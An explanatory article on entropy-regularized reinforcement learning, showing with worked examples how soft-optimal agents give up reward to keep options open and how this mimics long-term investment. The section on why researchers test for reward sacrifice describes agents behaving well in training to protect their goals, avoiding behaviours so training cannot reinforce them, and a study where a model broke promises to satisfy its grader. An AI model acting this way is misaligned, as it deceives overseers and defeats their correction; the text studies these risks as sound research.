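# Entropy Regularization and Option-Keeping That Looks Like Long-Term Investment in Reinforcement Learning Agents

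## What it means when an agent gives up reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An agent that has learned its task well should seldom turn down reward within its reach. However, some training methods also give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an agent may turn down reward to reach a place with more actions to choose from, even if none of them will ever lead to reward. Observers tend to assume that an agent that turns down reward is giving up a small gain now for a larger one later, but this need not be true of an agent trained with such a bonus.

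Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Door A gives 1 unit of reward immediately and leads to a state with a single action, which the agent repeats from then on. Door B gives no reward and leads to a room with four interchangeable actions, all of which keep the agent in the room, where it chooses again. No reward follows either door. An observer who repeatedly sees the agent take door B, but has never seen inside the room, will probably conclude, incorrectly, that the agent is investing by giving up 1 unit of reward now for something worth more later.

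### Reward, horizon and entropy

A state is the agent's situation at a given step, and actions are what the agent can do in that state. A policy gives the probability that the agent will choose each available action in each state. Task reward is the reward the designers assigned to the task, excluding any bonus the training algorithm adds. An agent makes a reward sacrifice when it chooses an action that yields less task reward now than another available action. For example, if door B yields 1 unit less task reward now than door A, an agent that takes door B sacrifices 1 unit.

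Most agents learn to maximize more than the next reward. They maximize the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, and usually each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The horizon is a rule of thumb, since rewards beyond it still count a little.

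In the two-door example, the return is 1 through door A and 0 through door B, whatever the value of γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later would have to exceed about 2.9 units to make door B the better choice. The observer uses this kind of arithmetic to conclude that if an agent maximizes return and still gives up 1 unit, a large enough reward must lie within its horizon.

The conclusion fails if the agent maximizes something other than return. Policy entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's action is in a state. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

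H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the agent has two actions. If it picks each half the time, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If it picks one of them 90% of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.33, and if it always picks the same one, to zero. With n equally likely actions the entropy is log n, so the room behind door B can supply up to log 4, about 1.39, at each step. The state behind door A has one action and can supply none.

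An entropy coefficient α, also called the temperature, converts entropy into units of reward, so at each step the agent collects its task reward plus α times its policy entropy. At α = 0.1, an agent that chooses evenly among the four actions earns a bonus of about 0.14 units. This is much less than the one unit at door A, but the agent earns it at every step it spends in the room.

Engineers had practical reasons for adding this term. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presented a widely used algorithm of this type and credited the framework to Brian Ziebart and others, whose work dates from 2008 onward. An agent with an entropy bonus explores more widely, and it gives equal probability to actions that look equally good instead of settling on one by accident. Ziebart had argued in 2010 that such policies also hold up better when the agent's model or estimates contain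 errors. In the paper's experiments, training was stable, with similar performance across random seeds. An established rival algorithm was well known for being sensitive to its settings. As α goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one.

### Why researchers test for reward sacrifice

Researchers look for reward sacrifices mostly to learn how far into the future a trained agent's goals extend. An agent whose goals extend past training has a reason to behave well during training, since good behavior may protect those goals from being changed, and to behave differently afterwards. During training, it may behave like an agent with no such goals. Willingness to give up present reward for later reward would be an early sign of the difference.

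Writers on AI safety forums discuss this as myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, defines a time-limited myopic agent as one that gives later reward no weight, which is γ = 0 in the notation above. The post treats deception as a sacrifice of reward now for reward later, and reduces it to a toy problem with one button. Pressing the button gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, where an episode is one complete run of the task. A myopic agent presses the button, while an agent that refrains gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid losing 10. In that respect, the agent that refrains resembles a system that passes up an easy gain in training for the sake of what comes after.

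*Non-myopia stories*, another forum post, calls a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current episode. Training gives no reward for outcomes beyond the episode, so an agent that gives up reward now for something after the episode ends seems to have acquired a goal nobody intended, which the post says would be dangerous. An agent that cares about what happens after its next update can influence that update through its behavior. It could act as well aligned as possible so that training changes it little, or avoid trying certain behaviors so that training can't reinforce them.

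*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes thinking about the future from valuing it. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game has to work out the replies several moves deep, even if its score depends only on that one prediction. Such lookahead is not worrying in itself, since only an agent that values the future should be willing to give up something now. The post also warns that a myopic training goal can produce a model that is not myopic, so researchers test the trained agent instead of relying on the γ in the training code.

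*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an early test of this kind. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a unit at the current step and raises it by a full unit at the next. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Agents trained with a plain learning algorithm almost always passed. Agents often failed when trained in large populations with population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and at intervals overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best-performing fifth. One likely reason is that the copying step favors agents that did well over a longer stretch, as cooperators do, even though cooperating never raises the reward at the current step.

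Recent tests give language models the same choice. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a model can claim 1 unit at any step, which ends the episode, or wait out all 20 steps and receive 2. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same task, but tells the model at each step how many minutes have passed and gives it a persona with an age and a level of "hedonic drive". For an agent that maximizes discounted reward, waiting from the start makes sense only if γ²⁰ is greater than one half, which requires a γ above roughly 0.966, or an effective horizon of about 29 steps. A tester might therefore read patience in this task as evidence of at least that much foresight.

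Waiting needs careful interpretation because claiming ends the episode, while each step of waiting keeps the agent in a state where it still has two actions. An agent that earned credit for entropy would have a reason to wait even if the final payoff were no larger than the immediate one.

### Rival explanations for the same choice

At least six explanations fit an agent that takes door B:

- Investment in later reward: the agent's estimates put more than 1 unit of discounted task reward beyond the door.
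- Credit for entropy: training counted a bonus for unpredictable action over all future steps, and the room allows more unpredictability than the state behind door A.
- Empowerment seeking: the agent favors states from which its actions can make a large difference to what happens next, and it treats the room as such a state.
- Information gathering: the agent has no good estimate of what lies behind door B and pays 1 unit to find out.
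- Random action: the policy gives every action some probability, and on this occasion door B came up.
- A habit left over from training: door B, or something like it, used to pay, and the response outlasted the payment.

Only investment shows the goal that the test was meant to reveal, which is to obtain task reward later. Information gathering comes close, since an agent usually explores to find possible rewards, but it doesn't imply that the agent expects a particular payoff.

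Researchers have already made mistakes of this kind. In late 2022 Murphy and a colleague tested whether language models look past the next word they produce. In more than a thousand prompts, they asked a model to choose at random between a toxic answer and a helpful one, labeled A and B. Three of four models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback tended to avoid the toxic answer's label, while the corresponding base models showed almost no preference. Because the letter itself is harmless, the researchers first took this as a sign that the models were anticipating the toxic words that would have to follow. Later they noticed that a model with no foresight could show the same preference if the letter had picked up a bad association from the text next to it. They concluded that they could not tell from the experiment which explanation was right.

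Apparent patience can also have a trivial cause. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that the language models they examined discounted future money three to eight times less steeply than people do, which looks like a long horizon. They then offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, under deadlines of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended on the position of the answer on the page, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Several leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 and o3 among them, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time, so the question was answerable. An observer who saw only the small model's long-term choices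 would have mistaken an effect of answer position for foresight.

The clearest case of an agent steadily giving up reward without investing in the future comes from Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. They also ran Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, this time without a population of agents and again with γ = 0, which gives future reward no weight. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time because its experience was skewed. An agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after having cooperated, which yields a reward of 0, and mostly defects after having defected, which yields −½. Defecting would have earned half a unit more in either situation, but the agent could not observe which situation it was in, and its estimates for the two actions stayed close enough for cooperation to persist.

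People disagree about whether more capable agents act from habit or from forecasts. In the comments under *Non-myopia stories*, one reader argued that a trained agent repeats whatever earned reward in training. Some of those behaviors may look far-sighted even though the agent never computes an expected result. Another reader replied that an agent able to plan would outperform one acting from habit, so selection would favor planners. This reply is persuasive for tasks where planning pays off and the agent's model of the world is accurate, but it does not help an observer tell which kind of agent took door B.

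A more basic limit of observation is that different aims can produce the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, a model that aims at its grader's approval and a model that aims at what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate these two aims, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed by fine-tuning copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, on invented documents. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, the model broke an explicit promise in order to finish 87% of the time, compared with 9% when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an earlier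 checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The evidence about the model's aim comes from the difference between the copies, because a single broken promise would have fit either aim.

The two doors call for the same treatment, especially when the proposed explanation is credit for entropy. Random action averages out over repeated trials, and further training can remove a habit, but an agent with credit for entropy still takes door B most of the time after training has converged, even when its estimates of task reward are exact. If the agent is retrained with α set to zero, it takes door A, although the doors haven't changed.

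## How a soft value function puts a price on available actions

The agent's preference for door B disappears at α = 0, so it comes entirely from the entropy bonus. We can calculate the size of this preference using two measures of a state's value. The soft value is the expected discounted task reward from that state onward plus α times the expected discounted entropy. The plain value is the expected discounted task reward alone, under the same policy. A soft-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest soft value, but that policy's plain value may be well below the highest achievable.

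### Deriving the soft Bellman equation

Take a state s with a finite list of actions. The soft value of taking action a there is the immediate task reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where E averages over any chance in where the action leads. Q leaves out the entropy of the current choice, because the agent earns that entropy for its whole set of probabilities and not for any single action. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a), the soft value of the state is

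V = Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a).

An agent that always takes the best action maximizes the first term and earns no entropy. An agent that chooses evenly earns the most entropy but takes bad actions as often as good ones. To find the best compromise, define

Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/α) and p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z.

The numbers p(a) are positive and add up to 1, so they are themselves a possible policy. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z, and putting this into the formula for V gives

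V = α log Z − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and p, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and p are the same. The agent therefore does best by choosing π = p, which gives

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

The formula for V(s), together with the definition of Q, is the soft Bellman equation. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang et al., 2017) uses the same identity to prove the version for continuous actions, in which an integral replaces the sum. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q instead of the logarithm of the sum, so *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the new expression a "soft" maximum. The formula for π(a) is the softmax policy.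 Each increase of α in an action's Q multiplies its odds against any other action by e, about 2.7. At α = 0.1, the agent takes an action about 2.7 times as often as an alternative whose Q is 0.1 lower, and about 22,000 times as often as one whose Q is 1 lower.

Because Q contains the soft value of the next state, V appears on both sides of the equation. An algorithm can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the formulas repeatedly. Haarnoja and colleagues showed that if two guesses differ by at most ε anywhere, they differ by at most γε after one round. All guesses therefore converge to the same solution.

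The price of available actions follows directly. If n actions all have the same value q, then

V = α log(n exp(q/α)) = q + α log n.

The agent credits the state with α log n on top of what any of its actions is worth. It makes no difference whether the actions lead to different places or are copies of one another. Actions must be nearly as good as the best one to count, however. At α = 0.1, adding an exact copy of a state's only action raises the soft value by 0.069. If the new action is worse by 0.1 units, the gain is 0.031, and if it is worse by half a unit, the gain is less than 0.001. (Economists use the same formula for the expected value of the best of several options whose worth is partly random.)

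### The two doors in numbers

The state behind door A has only one action, which gives neither reward nor entropy, so the state's soft value V satisfies V = γV and must be zero. Choosing door A is therefore worth exactly its reward of 1 unit.

In the room behind door B, each of the four actions pays nothing and leads back to the room, so each is worth γV. The soft Bellman equation becomes

V = γV + α log 4, so V = α log 4 / (1−γ) = 0.1 × 1.386 / 0.1 = 1.386.

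The agent enters the room one step after choosing the door, so door B is worth 0.9 × 1.386, or 1.248. That is 0.248 more than door A. Dividing this difference by α and taking the exponential gives odds of about 12 to 1, so the agent takes door B about 92% of the time. On average it collects 0.08 units of task reward, compared with 1 for an agent that always takes door A.

For n actions in the room, the odds in favor of door B have a simple form:

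n^(γ/(1−γ)) × exp(−1/α) = n⁹ / e¹⁰.

With three actions, door B is worth 0.989, just under the reward at door A, and the agent chooses door B 47% of the time. It chooses door B 2% of the time with two actions and 99% of the time with five. Its preference switches to door B when the number of actions rises from three to four. A designer could cause this switch by accident, such as by listing one button twice under different names. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) point out in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* that such changes in the number of actions don't affect reinforcement learning without an entropy term.

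The entropy credit matters only when the competing rewards are similar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a clearly better action can outweigh the entropy term. If door A gave a reward of 2 units instead of 1, the agent would take door B about once in 2,000 trials.

The payment at door A that would make the agent indifferent between the doors is

γα log n / (1−γ).

The indifference payment is 1.248 for the default settings. The table gives it for other values of γ, along with the probability that the agent takes door B when door A gives a reward of 1. Every case uses four actions and α = 0.1.

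| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Indifference payment | Chance of door B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.139 | 0.02% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.555 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.248 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.634 | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 13.72 | over 99.99% |

The agent starts to prefer door B when γ passes about 0.878. Retrained with longer and longer horizons, the agent would turn down the immediate unit only once the horizon was long enough, and would then turn down larger and larger immediate rewards. Investment in later reward produces the same pattern. At γ = 0.9, the agent has to stay in the room for at least 16 steps before the accumulated entropy bonus outweighs the unit it gave up. In a sense the agent does look ahead, but the reward it anticipates is a bonus that the training algorithm adds.

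The agent's behavior can look exactly like investment. Suppose the designers replace the room with a corridor that has a single action and gives 0.139 units of task reward at every step. The corridor has the same soft value as the room, 1.386, so the agent takes door B equally often. Door B has a plain value of 1.248 when it leads to the corridor, which makes it a good investment, but a plain value of zero when it leads to the room. An observer who sees only the agent's choices between the doors can't tell which of the two lies behind door B, no matter how many choices they see.

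### The most task reward that entropy can cost

The entropy bonus is limited at each step, and this puts a ceiling on how much task reward a soft-optimal agent can lose. Let π be the soft-optimal policy and π* a policy that maximizes task reward. Write J for the plain value of a policy and S for its expected discounted entropy. Three facts give the result:

- J(π) + αS(π) ≥ J(π*) + αS(π*), because π has the highest soft value of any policy.
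- S(π*) ≥ 0, because the entropy of a choice among finitely many actions is never negative.
- S(π) ≤ log|A| / (1−γ), where |A| is the number of actions in the largest action set, because the entropy at each step is at most log|A| and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ).

Combining them gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ αS(π) ≤ α log|A| / (1−γ).

In the two-door example, the ceiling on the loss is 1.386 units, and the agent actually loses 0.92. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proves a more general version that covers any bounded bonus or penalty of this kind.

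If an agent loses more than this in expected task reward, entropy credit alone cannot explain the loss. The agent may not have finished training, its value estimates may be wrong, or it may be pursuing something else. The ceiling applies to total discounted task reward, not to the reward given up at a single step. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with the default settings almost always gives up 3 units at some choice. Entropy can account for at most 1.386 of them, so part of the sacrifice is an investment that must return at least 1.6 units in later task reward.

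The ceiling is most useful when γ is moderate. It rises slowly with the number of actions, from 1.386 with 4 actions to about 6 with 400. But raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten, and entropy credit could then still account for a loss of 13 units.

For small α, the ceiling is also far above what the agent loses. Halving α to 0.05 halves the ceiling to 0.693, but the agent takes door B only about once in 2,000 trials and loses about 0.0005 units on average. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that in finite problems where every state has the same actions, the loss shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the smallest amount of discounted task reward by which any inferior action falls short of the best one. It also proves a lower bound that shrinks at the same exponential rate, so the exponent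 cannot be improved. The states in the two-door example have different numbers of actions, but the odds of taking door B, which falls short by 1 unit, still include the corresponding factor exp(−1/α).

The strength of the effect therefore depends heavily on the settings. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the agent prefers door A whenever α is below about 0.080, and its losses become negligible when α is slightly lower still. At α = 0.1, it gives up nearly all the available task reward.

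### Extra routes, loops and long detours

The room is an extreme case because the agent can stay there forever. Mohammadpour and colleagues describe two smaller, undiscounted problems that separate the effect of having more actions from that of being able to repeat them.

Suppose an agent can go from the starting state straight to the end, or through an intermediate state that offers n interchangeable actions, all leading to the same end. The task reward is the same on every route. The intermediate state has a soft value of α log n, so the odds in favor of the detour are n to 1, and the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n+1). With nine actions, that is 10% of the time. Because α cancels out, lowering it does not restore an even split, although setting it to exactly zero removes the preference. If the direct route has a higher reward, the choice does depend on α. At α = 0.1,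 the agent favors the nine-action detour unless the direct route's reward is at least 0.22 units higher.

Loops can do more damage. In the other problem, the agent has one action that ends the episode and n actions that return it to the same state, and every action earns the same reward r. When r is negative, each step has a cost, and an agent that cares only about task reward leaves at once. With X = exp(V/α), the soft Bellman equation turns into

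X = exp(r/α) × (nX + 1),

and solving it shows that the agent leaves with probability 1 − n exp(r/α) at each step. Take four loops and α = 0.1. If each step costs 0.2 units, the agent leaves with probability 0.46 and takes 2.2 steps on average. At a cost of 0.15 it takes 9.3 steps and pays about 1.4 units in all, where leaving at once would have cost 0.15. At a cost of 0.139, which is α log 4, the probability of leaving reaches zero and the soft value becomes infinite. Below that cost, the entropy from the loops more than pays for each step, and the equation has no finite solution.

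Discounting keeps the value finite by limiting the total entropy an agent can collect, but the agent may still linger. Mohammadpour and colleagues showed this in a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions. The agent starts in one corner and loses 1 unit of reward at every step until it reaches the opposite corner. Each dimension adds two actions, forward and back. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.4, an agent trained with the usual entropy bonus took a very long time to reach the goal in grids of more than six dimensions. When they divided the entropy coefficient by the logarithm of the number of actions, the agent stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

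The breakdown occurs about where the formula for n equal actions predicts. In d dimensions the agent has 2d actions, so its entropy bonus can be up to 0.4 × log(2d) per step, which is 0.994 in six dimensions and 1.056 in seven. The penalty for each step is 1. From seven dimensions on, an agent that moves at random therefore gains more from the bonus than it loses in task reward, and reaching the goal ends that gain.

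When there is no discounting and the agent's actions have certain results, the entropy credit amounts to counting routes. Suppose reward comes only at the end, and outcome x earns task reward r(x). Let R(x) = exp(r(x)/α), and let W(s) = exp(V(s)/α) for each state s. The soft Bellman equation then becomes a plain sum: W(s) is the total of W over the states that the agent's actions lead to, and at an outcome it equals R(x). Working back from the outcomes, W at the start adds up R(x) once for every route to x. The agent chooses each next state in proportion to its W. When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, the intermediate terms cancel, and the route ends up with probability R(x) divided by W at the start. If n(x) different routes lead to outcome x, the agent reaches it with probability

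n(x)R(x) / Σ n(x′)R(x′),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x′. A factor of n in the number of routes is thus worth as much as α log n of extra task reward.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, proved this result while looking for a way to generate candidate drug molecules. They wanted a program that assembles molecules from parts and produces each one with a probability proportional to its reward, so that chemists would receive a varied set of promising candidates. Because the same molecule can often be put together in many different orders, entropy-based methods favor molecules with many possible assembly orders, and the advantage of larger molecules grows exponentially with size. If ten distinct parts could go together in any order, there would be 3.6 million routes to the finished molecule, compared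 with 120 for one made of five parts. An observer might conclude that the program had found something valuable in large molecules. (The bias is removable: Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, cancel the factor n(x) by adjusting the reward.)

The two-door example fits the same description. If the agent spent exactly nine steps in the room without discounting, it would have n⁹ possible action sequences behind door B and only one behind door A, and the odds would be n⁹ / e¹⁰, the same as before. Discounting makes an endless stay equivalent to γ/(1−γ) steps, which is nine at γ = 0.9.

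### When actions are continuous

Robots usually choose quantities such as a steering angle or a motor torque, which can take any value in a range. The policy is then a probability density π(a), and the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral:

H = −∫ π(a) log π(a) da.

An agent that chooses evenly over a range of width w has an entropy of log w. The entropy now depends on the width of the range rather than the number of actions, so its value changes with the units used to measure that width. It is zero for a range of width 1 and negative for anything narrower. For instance, a range from −0.005 to 0.005 allows an entropy of at most log 0.01, or about −4.6.

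Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designers express acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of meters per second squared. The change of units should not affect the best policy, but it makes the numbers about 11,800 times as large, which raises the entropy by about 9.4. At α = 0.1, this adds 0.94 units of reward per step. The agent behaves as before if every policy collects this extra reward for the same number of steps, but its behavior can change if some policies end the episode sooner or some states have more quantities to control than others.

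The number of joints a robot controls has a similarly arbitrary effect. If each of k joints accepts values from −β to β, the highest possible entropy is k log(2β). Each additional joint raises this maximum by 0.69 at β = 1, leaves it unchanged at β = 0.5, and lowers it by 1.6 at β = 0.1.

The units used to measure actions can also distort the choice of α. A common version of soft actor-critic adjusts α during training, raising it whenever the policy's entropy is below a target. The usual target is minus the number of quantities the agent controls, so −1 for a single quantity. An agent restricted to the range from −0.005 to 0.005 cannot reach that target, because its entropy is at most −4.6. The algorithm then raises α without limit, and the task reward counts for less and less.

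A soft value function penalizes precise control, because keeping continuous actions within a narrow range can give negative entropy. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1, twice. A negative first number leads to a good state, where a second number within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −20. A first number of zero or more leads to a bad state, where every second number gives −1. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the soft value is about −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one. To get the reward in the good state, the agent has to keep to a range of width 0.2, and the resulting entropy of −1.6 more than cancels the reward. In the bad state it can use the whole range, and the resulting entropy of 0.69 offsets most of the penalty.

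An exactly soft-optimal agent would go to the bad state a little under 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on the problem with a single bell curve as its policy, and the curve settled around the middle of the numbers that lead to the bad state. Proximal policy optimization, a popular algorithm they used to represent methods without the maximum-entropy objective, learned to go to the good state.

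The ceiling on lost task reward does not apply to problems with continuous actions. Its proof assumed that entropy is never negative, but a policy restricted to a narrow enough range of continuous actions can have arbitrarily negative entropy. Zhang and colleagues proved that they can add states to any such problem so that the soft-optimal policy earns as little task reward as the worst policy for the original problem, while the best achievable task reward stays the same. So for a robot with continuous controls, a large loss of task reward does not by itself rule out entropy as the cause.

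## Entropy in the policy update and entropy in the return

The soft-optimal agent takes door B because its value estimates include the entropy it will collect in the room. Many algorithms with an entropy term leave out this future entropy, and agents trained with them take door A. People describe both kinds of agent as "trained with an entropy bonus", so an observer can't tell from that phrase whether entropy could explain why an agent gave up reward.

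Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, named the two uses of entropy. With an entropy cost, entropy counts only when the algorithm updates the policy at the current state. With an entropy reward, the algorithm adds entropy to the reward at every step and sums it over the future. Soft actor-critic uses both.

### The naive and the proper update

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, had already compared the two for policy gradient methods. These methods run the agent, record how much reward followed each action, and adjust the policy's parameters so that actions with good results become more likely. In the formulas below, ∇ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. V(s₀) is a learned estimate of the return from the current state, and H₀, H₁, H₂ and so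 on are the policy's entropies at the current step and the steps after it. The usual update, which Schulman and colleagues call "naive", is

∇log π(a₀) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V(s₀)) + α∇H₀.

Their "proper" update is

∇log π(a₀) × (r₀ + γ(r₁ + αH₁) + γ²(r₂ + αH₂) + … − V(s₀)) + α∇H₀.

Both updates end with the entropy term α∇H₀, which pushes the policy at the current state toward choosing all actions with equal probability. The bracket measures how much better the outcome was than expected after the action. In the naive update it contains only task reward, so an action earns no credit for leading to a state where the policy has high entropy. In the proper update it also contains the later entropies, and V(s₀) becomes an estimate of soft value. Schulman and colleagues write the entropy as a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform and the number of actions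 is fixed, the two forms differ only by a constant. They compare this penalty to mental effort: the naive update includes the effort of the present decision but leaves out the effort that the decision will require later.

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic. Here the difference comes down to one term in the target that the critic learns to predict:

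entropy cost only: r + γ Σ π(a′) Q(s′, a′)

entropy reward: r + γ [Σ π(a′) Q(s′, a′) + αH(s′)].

Anyone who can read the training code can find out from this line which kind of agent it produces.

### The two doors again

The proper update includes the room's future entropy in the value of door B, which adds 1.248 units at the default settings, while the naive update leaves that entropy out. In both cases, the entropy cost then turns the doors' values into a softmax policy. The odds in favor of door B are about 12 to 1 with entropy reward and about 1 to 22,000 with entropy cost alone.

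| Where entropy enters | Common methods | Value of door A | Value of door B | Chance of door B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update only | A3C, A2C, standard PPO | 1 | 0 | 0.005% |
| Policy update and return | Soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic | 1 | 1.248 | 92% |

A2C is advantage actor-critic, a standard policy gradient method, and A3C is its asynchronous version. PPO is proximal policy optimization. Haarnoja and colleagues made the same distinction in 2018, contrasting their algorithm with earlier actor-critic methods that use entropy only as a regularizer. A method's name is still weak evidence of where entropy enters, because a programmer can easily add entropy to the rewards that A2C or PPO receives. Schulman and colleagues did this to build their proper version of A2C.

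An agent trained with entropy cost alone would still choose evenly among the four actions if it ever entered the room. It treats entropy as a soft-optimal agent with γ = 0 would, but it considers task reward over its full horizon of ten steps. It goes through door B 92% of the time when the corridor that gives 0.139 units of reward at every step is behind it, but almost never when the room is there instead. A soft-optimal agent chooses door B equally often in both cases.

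The number of actions available at the current state can still matter. Adding a second copy of door B would double the agent's chance of going through either copy, to about 1 in 11,000. Extra actions inside the room would not change the probability of choosing either door. For this reason, Yu and colleagues advise against describing entropy cost as a one-step lookahead bonus. A bonus for the entropy of the next state would add 0.125 units to door B and nothing to door A, whereas entropy cost gives neither door an advantage.

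Some algorithms also penalize the KL divergence between the new policy and the current one, to keep each update small. *Advanced Policies* (Lee, 2020), since substantially revised, shows that this penalty leaves the objective and its optimum unchanged. At the doors, a soft-optimal agent's log odds in favor of door B should end up at about 2.5, or a 92% chance of choosing it. With α = 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.9, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the agent reaches the same probability more slowly. The penalty therefore can neither cause nor remove a lasting preference for the room.

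Schulman and colleagues tested the naive and proper updates on Atari video games in 2017. They trained A2C for 320 million frames with α = 0.01 and three random seeds, and the proper version performed the same or possibly better. They had tuned the settings only for the naive version, so the result is slightly more favorable to entropy reward than it looks. But option-keeping had little chance to appear, because an Atari game offers the same actions in every state. These games use at most 18 actions, so the bonus would be at most 0.029 units per step.

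### Agents that avoid finishing

As in the loop problem, an entropy bonus can lead an agent to put off ending an episode, even when every state has the same actions. Yu and colleagues built a small task called SimpleChain to show this in training. The agent starts at the left end of a row of five nodes. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1, where anything below 0.8 means left and the rest means right. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the last node, which ends the episode.

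An agent that picks its number uniformly from the whole range has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69. With α fixed at 0.2, this adds about 0.14 units of reward per step, or 0.09 after the step penalty, for every step on which the agent fails to finish. Because only one random move in ten goes right, it would need about 9,200 steps on average to reach the last node by accident. Over the effective horizon of 100 steps that Yu and colleagues used, wandering yields nearly 9 units. Going straight to the end takes four steps and loses at most 0.2 units of task reward, but the agent must also keep its actions within a range of width 0.2. Such a narrow policy has an entropy of −1.6, which subtracts another 0.32 units per step.

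Yu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on this task with nine random seeds, and it made almost no progress. Its value estimates kept rising as it learned to collect entropy. They also trained two variants with the same settings:

- SACLite removes entropy from the critic's target and keeps it in the policy update, so it has entropy cost but no entropy reward.
- SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its moving average, so that the bonus averages about zero.

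Both variants learned to finish. Since SACLite used the same α, randomness in the current actions did not cause soft actor-critic to fail. When Yu and colleagues let the algorithm adjust α during training, soft actor-critic eventually succeeded every time, but it learned more slowly. Its return favors wandering until α times the entropy falls below the penalty of 0.05 per step. If the agent still chooses actions uniformly over the whole range, α has to fall from 0.2 to about 0.07.

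Yu and colleagues call the underlying problem reward inflation. The algorithm adds entropy to every step before the end of an episode, but it sets the value of everything after the end to zero. Suppose the bonus is a constant c. An episode of T steps then collects

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With c = 0.139 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.55 units for four steps, 5.5 for fifty, and 13.9 for an episode that never ends. If no episode can end, the total is 13.9 units under every policy, so the constant has no effect on the agent's choices. To confirm this, Yu and colleagues changed SimpleChain so that the agent could stay at the last node indefinitely without penalty. All three algorithms, with α adjusted during training, learned to go there and stay.

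Yu and colleagues stopped each run of SimpleChain after 50 steps, but the critic estimated value as though the task continued. An agent could therefore lose its future entropy bonus only by reaching the last node, not by running out of time. The bonus becomes a penalty when continuous actions have a narrow range, because the entropy is then negative, and the agent may end an episode early to avoid it.

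Schulman and colleagues had come across the same effect in 2017 with soft Q-learning on Atari. They compared a version with an entropy bonus to one with a penalty for departing from a uniform policy. The two differ by α log n per step, which is constant within a game. The bonus version did slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, and the penalty version did worse. They suspected the advantage came from the constant, since a positive constant encourages longer episodes, and in many games a longer episode means a higher score. They ran each version only twice per game, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

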